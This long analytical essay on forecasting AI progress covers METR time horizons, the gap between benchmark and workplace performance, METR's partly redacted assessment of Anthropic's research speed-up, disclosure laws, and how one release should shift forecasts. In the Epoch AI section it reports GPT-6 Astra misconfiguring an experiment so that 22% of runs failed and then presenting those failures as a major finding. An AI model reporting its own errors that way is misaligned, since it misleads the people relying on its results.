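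The index is also much broader than software. A model could gain many points by getting better at 3D modeling or video, which would not help a company's programmers. Freelance projects also have written briefs and a clear end, because the client and the freelancer had to agree on what to pay for. Inside a company, people often start work before anyone has decided what the result should be.

### Office work at Epoch AI

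Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, where goals are often less clear. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October results for six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Staff graded the output against a list of requirements, using the standards they apply to each other's work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

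None of the work was good enough to use without changes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and had plenty of examples to follow, but its chart was cluttered, while the human designer's was simple.

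A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements are not independent, but the pattern would be similar. Most of the increase in finished work comes after the average score is already high. An employer could see little benefit when the average score rises from 40% to 65%, and then a great deal when it rises from 90% to 99%.

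Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong found that still none met the standard for an employee. So even the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index didn't mean a model could do this work alone.

The test may make progress look slower than it is. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining ones will always look too hard for models. Models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work, so a programmer's job may be closer to automation than a graphic designer's.

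### Very large projects

The most impressive examples of AI programming are rewrites of entire programs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes converting about 535,000 lines of Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. It took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read carefully, so he had to rely heavily on tests and other automatic checks.

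GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and that the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

These projects prove that AI can sometimes do such work. A forecaster can't use them to estimate how often it succeeds, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed. If 1,000 companies tried a large rewrite and only 1% succeeded, there would still be ten success stories to publish. Companies have little reason to publicize failed rewrites. The two companies also had an interest in reporting success, since Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot.

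Rewrites also suit AI unusually well because, as in MirrorCode, an agent can answer most questions by running the old program. Successful rewrites therefore don't show that AI could have written the original programs, even though the amount of code would be similar.

To calculate a success rate for such projects, someone would have to list the attempts before knowing how they ended. OpenAI's records of delegated tasks come closer to such a list because they include failures, but the tasks are much shorter.

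### Naam's comparison

Naam found that the 80% time horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one for Google's. He estimated the benchmark horizons by converting a model's ECI score into the horizon METR would be expected to measure. For the workplace horizons, he used OpenAI's report and similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

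He also compares the internal horizons with the benchmark horizon of the best AI available anywhere, which he puts at 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The horizon in the *AI 2027* scenario also exceeds the two companies' internal horizons, by factors of 111 and 114.

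OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If we treat tasks of two to four hours as 2.8-hour tasks and those of four to eight hours as 5.7-hour tasks (the geometric midpoints), we can fit METR's logistic curve to the two rates for each month:

| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

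The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his internal horizon looks reasonable. But both 80% horizons are guesses about tasks much shorter than the ones in the data. Because the success rates are rounded to whole percentages, the October figure could be anywhere from 13 to 21 minutes.

Naam's benchmark horizons are less certain, because converting an index score into hours adds a lot of error. We can avoid the conversion by using the model from April 2026, which has a measured 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. That is about 15 times as long as 12 minutes, and OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October. The gap is therefore real, and a factor of 33 is plausible.

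The larger ratios are less certain. Starting from 3.1 hours in April and doubling every 3.6 months gives about seven hours on September 1, not 26.7. Using seven hours, the ratios for the best AI available would be about 35 for OpenAI and 47 for Google.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The table shows the same for March to October, when the 80% horizon hardly moved. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's new trend, which doubles every 3.6 months, but faster than the original trend, which doubled every seven. Measured against the new trend, the gap at 50% grew only from about 11-fold to 16-fold. So Naam's evidence for a large gap is much stronger than his evidence for slow progress.

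### Objections to the comparison

In an addendum, Naam lists three objections to his argument: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied, and some of the tasks may be impossible. The first objection has limited force, because the gap is still about 15-fold when we use METR's measured horizon instead of an ECI score.

If Anthropic's models are ahead, that can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41 either, since Naam calculated them from the scores of the models that OpenAI and Google used. An Anthropic lead could explain part of the larger ratios, which compare those companies' internal results with the best AI anywhere. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Until it does, outsiders can't test whether its models do much better on delegated work.

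The most serious of the three objections is that some real tasks are impossible. Researchers may ask for something that can't be done, give an agent the wrong files, or abandon an idea halfway through. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, but nobody screens the requests made in an ordinary working day. If 20% of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect AI could succeed on only 80%.

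If 20% of the tasks in each group were impossible, agents in October would have succeeded on 58% of the remaining tasks in the shorter group and 44% in the longer one. Their 80% horizon would have been 19 minutes in March and 44 minutes, instead of 16, in October. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore make the gap look almost three times as large as it is and hide most of the growth.

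The 20% is only an illustration, and the true share could be far lower. OpenAI could estimate it by asking researchers to attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed. A 50% horizon is less affected, which is another reason to compare horizons at 50%. Under the same assumption, October's 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 hours to 4.1.

### What could cause the gap, and will it shrink?

A constant gap would push back a forecast's dates without changing the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. The delay will be shorter if the causes of the gap fade as models improve, and longer if they get worse as tasks get longer.

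Part of the gap may exist because METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR's times are for people new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, the same task would count as shorter. In the earlier example of a repair that takes an employee one hour and a newcomer four, this difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to about eightfold. Better models can't close this part of the gap, because it comes from how people count hours. Correcting for it also doesn't make AI more useful to an employer, who cares how long the employee would have taken.

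The employee is faster because they know things the agent doesn't, such as why a piece of code exists or which customers depend on it. Agents with better memory and search could find more of this information, and companies can write more of it down and give agents access. So this part of the gap should shrink, but how fast depends on employers as well as models.

Unclear goals are a harder problem. A person who gets a vague request can ask questions, guess what the boss wants, or notice that the request makes no sense. METR's judgment tasks and Epoch AI's office tests suggest that models are still weak at this, though they have improved. A model could learn to ask better questions, but companies have less to train on when nobody can say exactly what counts as success.

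Maintainers can write down some of their standards for the quality that tests miss, as they did for FrontierCode, and scores on that benchmark rose quickly once companies had something to measure. Other standards are hard to state in advance, such as whether a design will make next year's changes easier.

A fixed share of tasks would remain impossible however good the models became. If that share is small, it will matter little for a forecast of when AI can do half of delegated work, but a great deal for one that requires 95% success. A better model might still save a manager time by reporting early that a request is impossible, though OpenAI's measure would presumably count that as a failure.

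## What do AI companies know that the public does not?

OpenAI could settle several of these questions from its own records, which include the tasks its agents failed. Forecasters who draw a trend through public releases have no such records, and they can't see models that a company has finished but not released. The missing information can bias the trend in different directions:

| What outsiders lack | Likely effect on a trend through public releases |
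|---|---|
| Unreleased models | The trend is too low, and also too shallow if companies hold back more than they used to. |
| The date a company finished a model | The trend is late, and its slope is wrong if the delay before release has changed. |
| Full results by task | Either direction. Outsiders can't remove tasks with weak tests, which raise scores, or impossible tasks, which lower them. |
| Failed training runs | Progress looks more certain than it was, so forecasts for the next model are too confident and probably too high. |
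| Internal usage records | AI looks better at real work than it is, if forecasters judge by benchmarks alone. |
| AI's contribution to building each model | No effect on past scores, but a straight extrapolation will be too slow if AI contributes more to each new model. |

### Delays before release

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has a chart showing when staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview and when it was released. For Mythos 5.2, the delay between internal access and release was at least 47 days, since METR had finished testing an early version by September 23 and the model was released on November 9.

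If companies held every model for 47 days before release, the public trend would be 47 days late but have the right slope. A change in the delay distorts the slope. Suppose a company finishes two models 12 months apart, and releases the first after four months and the second after one. The releases are only nine months apart, so progress looks a third faster than it was. A chart that dated old models by release and new ones by internal access would exaggerate the rate of progress in the same way.

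### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 5, 2026 is the most detailed outside account of what Anthropic has learned from such records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment between August 12 and October 29. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, several kinds of training data, staff numbers, and the company's forecasts for a future model.

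*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor got access to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own scores for them. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capability work. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

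Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks contain. The team would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Those two numbers express the team's judgment and don't come from a statistical calculation, though some commentators present them as a confidence interval.

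### Anthropic's version of the ECI

Most of the evidence that METR could publish on the pace of progress comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI also covers models that Anthropic never released. For those models, METR used the date when most of Anthropic's staff got access.

*dprkay's Shortform*, a forum user's reanalysis of METR's chart, estimates that the AECI rose by about 29 points a year after October 2025 (dprkay, 2026). According to METR's main analysis, this is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which implies that the earlier rate was about 15 points a year. A 47-day delay before release would have left public models about two points behind internal ones at the old rate, and would leave them nearly four points behind at the new rate, so the gap grows even if the delay stays the same.

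The estimate of 1.9 depends on several choices:

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row shows that assumptions matter at least as much, especially the one about how difficulty varies among a benchmark's tasks. That assumption has a large effect on the newest models' scores because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

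METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Either way, 1.9 is an estimate for one company, and applying it to the whole industry would probably overestimate the pace.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

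METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, that guess implies the pace would be 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

So far, AI mainly helps people do research. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs of it doing so.

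Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One said hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay quotes another who favored a factor other than AI, but Anthropic had blacked out what it was. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Developers in METR's 2025 trial, after all, thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

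Anthropic's code output gives another rough check. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the code was as good and as concise as before. In a simple model where coding and all other work matter equally, output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, output only doubles. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

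The safety nonprofit Redwood Research was skeptical of an even smaller figure than the 12 in the polls. Its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic values its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, meetings and thinking included. The post calls this very unlikely, but says the author would radically shorten their timelines if they believed it.

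### A one-time jump?

METR fitted a steeper line to the models after October 2025, but part of the rise may have come from a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. It suggests that the gain may therefore be temporary, with later models improving more slowly. It also warns that Anthropic may optimize more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own scores.

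dprkay found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the published points quite well. That slope is about 25 points a year, so a jump of only four points would be enough to match the 29 points that METR's line gains in a year. Over the following six months, the two lines would move just two points further apart. Epoch AI's scores for individual models have error margins of about three points, so it could take a year or more to tell the lines apart.

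METR says newer unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible than a jump alone. After a single jump, scores should rise at the old rate again, but these models continued to pull away from the old trend. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support a jump with no change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

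This is a good argument against a jump alone, but it doesn't rule out a jump combined with a smaller increase in slope. METR's statement about training compute might not rule that out either, because dprkay thinks it may apply only to the change in slope. Still, dprkay prefers a view close to METR's, in which progress is now about twice as fast as before but was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

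The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts begun in 2024 and still updated, accepting the steeper slope but disputing its cause. The leading scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's scores didn't make their own twofold speed-up until late 2025. Each company thus sped up once, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up can't be the result of the same advance in reasoning training, reaching the company later.

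This would help explain why the speed-up is smaller when METR includes other developers, since some of them had already made the change. It conflicts with METR's 80% guess, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that guess. Results from 2027 may help decide between the two explanations. If Anthropic only caught up with an older method, its scores should continue along a straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is the cause and its contribution keeps growing, the line should steepen again.

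### What Cotra and Davidson infer

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She accepts the central estimate and argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Because capability depends on both training compute and better methods, she reasons that better methods must account for the whole acceleration if the growth of training compute has not sped up.

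Suppose compute and methods each used to supply half of the progress. If compute still supplies 0.5, doubling the total from 1 to 2 requires methods to supply 1.5, three times as much as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experiments matter equally, so progress in methods rises with the square root of labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much labor.

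The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

These figures are based on the assumption that AI caused the entire speed-up. If AI accounts for only 80% of a doubling, the labor needed falls from nine times to just under seven times. Cotra allows for such uncertainty with a range of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research has already used up some of the easier ideas.

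She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 in the staff polls. But the same arithmetic applied to METR's range gives anything from under three to 25, and people's estimates of their own speed are unreliable, so the match is weak support. More worryingly, she points out that if better models keep speeding up the work on their successors, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

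In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he expected, because AI is both better at research and improving faster than he had realized. He sees only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

AI progress accelerates only if better models add to the supply of research labor, the extra labor adds to total research effort even if computing power doesn't grow, and the extra effort produces still better models. The gains from this loop must also outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

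Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. His view of the second changed less. If extra labor has doubled the pace of progress without a matching rise in computing power, a shortage of computing power doesn't prevent a large speed-up, though some economists had expected it to. The shortage could still limit progress later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, so they can't arrive much faster than the computing power those runs need.

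He updated only slightly on the third stage because he thinks some recent gains came from progress becoming easier, as with reinforcement learning. He adds that anyone who doubts AI's role in the speed-up should update more on this stage, since something must have made research more productive. But that doesn't necessarily support the case for runaway progress, because if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic benefited from a method it can adopt only once.

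Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that matters most for Davidson's second stage, but Anthropic redacted the details behind it. Even without a runaway loop, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and he thinks society is not ready for that.

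### How far to trust a redacted report

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

METR saw the redacted material before reaching its conclusions, so the redactions don't by themselves make those conclusions wrong. Refusing METR's requests for data would be more serious, because it could change what METR concluded. But the redactions leave readers unable to look for mistakes. Readers can partly check the pace of progress using the AECI points and Epoch AI's public index, but they can hardly check the 80% figure.

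METR's record is a reason to give its judgment some weight. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research and found the evidence inadequate, although it agreed on other grounds that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no." According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR has criticized the latest redactions too, while acknowledging that it could lose access in future because of such criticism.

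Anthropic's next risk report, in August, shows how much a public summary can leave out. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

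The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. The error margins on the estimate of 1.9 are too wide to show whether the factor has reached two.

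### The argument over disclosure

Anthropic told METR that the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, gave the same reason and added that the details were commercially sensitive. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Not wanting to speed up competitors is a serious reason to withhold the details if one thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that it was, and called on the industry to slow down.

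The case for disclosure is that the same evidence is relevant to decisions made well beyond Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that the public has had to learn about AI and its risks mainly from the companies developing it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out, so it had a commercial interest in what people believed about its progress. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning and said the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

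Anthropic's reason is strongest for details that would help a rival copy a method and weaker for a summary figure such as AI's share of the speed-up, though even that could help rivals decide where to invest. The company could show the full evidence to people who don't build AI. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but he wants Congress to subpoena the complete version, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed. A second evaluator with METR's access could also check its reading of the evidence without making anything public.

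### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require companies to publish benchmark scores or say how much AI speeds up their research. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They can redact trade secrets but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

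The law does cover unreleased models in one respect. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company might include capability results, but it doesn't have to give scores by task or the dates when it finished its models, and the summaries are not public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and closely follows California's approach. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours but, like California's law, doesn't create a public record of capability.

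The EU's AI Act comes closest to making companies hand over their results. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties and evaluate models itself, but officials have to protect trade secrets, so forecasters might never see what the officials learn. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Companies could argue that this exemption covers the unreleased models in METR's assessment.

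## How much should one new release change a forecast?

Because so little of this evidence becomes public, outside forecasters mostly revise their dates when a new model comes out. One release rarely justifies moving a date by more than a few months. Forecasters have often moved their dates further than that, and some have had to move them back.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 two and a half months later. METR estimated their 50% time horizons at about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and, after a correction, about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. A week before the second release, METR had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.3 months. At that pace, two and a half months is 0.58 of a doubling, so the trend predicted a horizon of 5 × 2^0.58, or about 7.5 hours, for Opus 4.6.

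The surprise is log₂(12/7.5), or about 0.7 of a doubling. At 4.3 months per doubling, Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of schedule. If the growth rate hasn't changed, three months is also the most that this surprise can bring forward any later date. (Doublings are a fair unit here because Nguyen and Fithian found the scale close to even above 30 minutes.)

The 12-hour measurement is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings wide and includes the predicted 7.5 hours. The standard error is therefore about 0.9 doublings, which is larger than the gap between the measured and predicted horizons. In his analysis for METR, Barry found that leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7.2 hours but changed most other models' horizons by only 5–10%. A handful of public tasks could therefore account for the whole gap.

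Opus 4.6 scored five points higher than Opus 4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, when the usual pace would have added about three. The extra two points correspond to about 0.4 of a doubling. So Opus 4.6 was probably ahead of the trend, but by less than METR's central estimate implies.

A standard formula gives the share of a surprise that a forecaster should credit to the model rather than to measurement error:

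share = s² / (s² + m²)

- s is how far models' true horizons typically stray from the trend.
- m is the standard error of the measurement.

If s is half a doubling and m is 0.9, the forecaster should believe 24% of the surprise, and the best estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon from METR's data alone is about 8.4 hours. The value of s is a guess, but the forecaster should believe most of the surprise only if s is larger than m.

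### Why two points make a poor trend

The trend predicts growth of 0.58 doublings between these two models. The error in the difference between their horizons is about one doubling if the two errors are independent. Some of that error cancels because both models attempted the same tasks, but the noise is still about as large as the predicted growth. A line drawn through these two models alone would give a doubling time of two months, but that estimate would be unreliable.

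A longer series dilutes the noise. Take seven leading models that METR had measured on its new tasks by January 2026, from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The best line through them has a doubling time of 4.3 months, and adding Opus 4.6 shortens it to 4.1. The table shows how much the result depends on where in its interval Opus 4.6 really was:

| Models on the line | Doubling time if Opus 4.6's horizon is 5.3 hours | If it is 12 hours | If it is 66 hours |
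|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 only | 30 months | 2.0 months | 0.7 months |
| Five models, from February 2025 on | 4.9 months | 3.6 months | 2.3 months |
| Eight models, from March 2023 on | 4.4 months | 4.1 months | 3.6 months |

On the eight-model line, adding Opus 4.6 moves the date of a 200-hour horizon about eight weeks earlier, from late October to early September 2027. The two-model line would have reached 200 hours in October 2026.

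Later results favor the eight-model line over the two-model line. For late November 2026, the eight-model line gives 42 hours and the two-model line gives about 350 hours. METR's new trend line gives about 44 hours, though it is based on different tasks.

People make forecasts from such short spans. *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 49 days from GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, released 56 days apart, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had made a specific breakthrough. Using a somewhat less steep curve, it predicted that horizons would pass 60 hours in July 2026. METR's line hadn't reached 60 hours by late November.

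### GPT-5 and the case against faster growth

In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20 minutes. The forum user tdko called this strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. tdko expected GPT-5 to be the year's biggest release and couldn't see where a model with eight times its horizon would come from.

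One of the scenario's creators replied that the curve was a simplified version of their model. He agreed that progress looked slower than in the scenario, but said GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full model's path to superhuman coding in March 2027. Another commenter guessed from GPT-5's price and speed that it was no larger than GPT-4.1. If so, OpenAI had not used as much computing power as it could have, and GPT-5 was weak evidence of what a bigger model could do.

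GPT-5's result did little to show whether horizons were doubling every seven months or every four. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes in April. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to 133 minutes by August, and doubling every four months would have raised it to 175. GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes was very close to the slower prediction, but its interval ran from about one hour to four and a half hours, which included both predictions.

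Opus 4.5 came out in November, and METR first put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, about twice GPT-5's. In January, METR's new tasks raised its estimates for both GPT-5 and o3, which shortened the doubling time between them from 6.4 months to 4.5, although neither model had changed. The increase in GPT-5's estimate was 0.6 of a doubling, almost as large as the Opus 4.6 surprise.

tdko was right about the curve, though. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 80% horizon as only 27 minutes, nowhere near four hours. GPT-5 was good evidence against a curve that required a roughly tenfold rise within months. It was weak evidence against faster-than-exponential growth in general, because many such curves are nearly flat at first.

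It is hard to tell which growth curve is right, even from a whole series of releases. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted several curves to the data. The average date for reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 with steady doubling and November 2027 with a curve that steepens. This ten-month gap is much larger than the eight-week change in the forecast that Opus 4.6 justified.

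ryan_greenblatt also became more cautious that August. He had put the chance of AI fully automating its own research by the start of 2029 at 25%, and cut it to 15%. He was reacting to the whole year so far, in which he had thought much faster progress was possible, and GPT-5 was the latest disappointment. A reader asked whether he was updating too much on one model, since OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model that matched its competitors more than an impressive one. In 2026 he nearly doubled the probability again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts it a bit below 30% by the end of 2028, slightly higher than where he had started.

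### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest 50% horizon was 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend because recent growth might be faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours. She had reason to be careful, because in a similar exercise a year earlier she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark.

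Within weeks she called the forecast much too conservative. Her follow-up, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), relies less on the new 12-hour figure than on the long tasks Opus 4.6 had solved. Agents elsewhere had also written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, projects that would take people weeks or months. With ten months of fast progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

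Much of that change didn't depend on Opus 4.6. Two weeks after her January forecast, METR published a doubling time of 4.3 months for models released since 2023. Starting from Opus 4.5 and doubling at that rate gives a time horizon of about 40 hours at the end of 2026. The eight-model line, which includes Opus 4.6, gives about 51 hours, and starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours gives about 68. To get past 100, a forecaster also had to give weight to the large demonstration projects or expect growth to speed up further.

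METR's new trend line will reach a horizon of about 55 hours at the end of December, more than twice her January median but only about half her revised guess. The best model could be well above the line, however. Claude Fable 5.2's lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index suggests a horizon of around 100 hours, so her revised guess may be right. Her January forecast for that index was also low, at 169 compared with Fable 5.2's 174.

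Cotra changed her forecast for full automation of AI research much less. In January she gave it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, and after Opus 4.6 she thought 10% was about right again. She still expected models to lack research judgment and creativity, which METR's software tasks hardly test. But she no longer saw any solid trend that would rule out full automation soon.

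METR's own staff had guessed low too. An informal poll there around the end of 2025, when the longest published horizon was still under three hours, asked how long the best horizon would be at the end of 2026, assuming METR could still report a comparable figure. On average, 12 respondents gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours, and 10 gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours, which implies a median slightly above 20 hours. One forum reader thought even this was far above the trend. A model released in April 2026 passed 16 hours, and METR's line is now well above 32.

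The staff and Cotra both chose figures somewhat above the old seven-month trend but well below what the recent pace implied. That was a reasonable compromise while the evidence for faster growth was limited, but it also suggests that some of the surprise at Opus 4.6 came from forecasts that were too low rather than from an unusual model.

### Which models reach the chart, and which get noticed

METR's trend uses only models that set a record when they came out, and a record is partly luck. Suppose four companies release models with true horizons of exactly eight hours, and each measurement has a standard error of half a doubling. The highest of the four measurements will be about 11 hours on average. If the standard error is 0.9 doublings, as for Opus 4.6, the average will be about 15 hours. Measurement errors have grown as models approached the end of METR's task list, so some of the recent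 growth in records could come from larger errors. The effect is probably smaller than in this example, because models that attempt the same tasks share some of their errors.

To reduce this bias, a forecaster can plot every model from the leading companies, including disappointing ones, and follow the average of the best three. METR doesn't always provide enough data for this. In January it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were far behind the leaders at release.

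Releases also come in clusters. METR published results for Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. As tdko noted, Opus 4.6 had nearly triple the time horizon of Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than GPT-5.2. Someone following only one of the two companies would have concluded that progress had either sped up sharply or stopped. It is better to revise a forecast on a fixed schedule and consider all the new results together. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) considered Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 together and announced a tentative plan for quarterly updates.

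Differences in model size can look like changes in the pace of progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 with a horizon of 113 minutes, below GPT-5's, and one commenter on tdko's page took this as a sign that growth was leveling off. Another objected to comparing Anthropic's models with OpenAI's. Sonnet 4 had a horizon of 68 minutes four months earlier, so the Sonnet line's horizon was doubling about every six months. The second commenter added that Anthropic's larger Opus 4 had been somewhat ahead of Sonnet 4, and that an Opus 4.5 with the same lead over Sonnet 4.5 would roughly match GPT-5.

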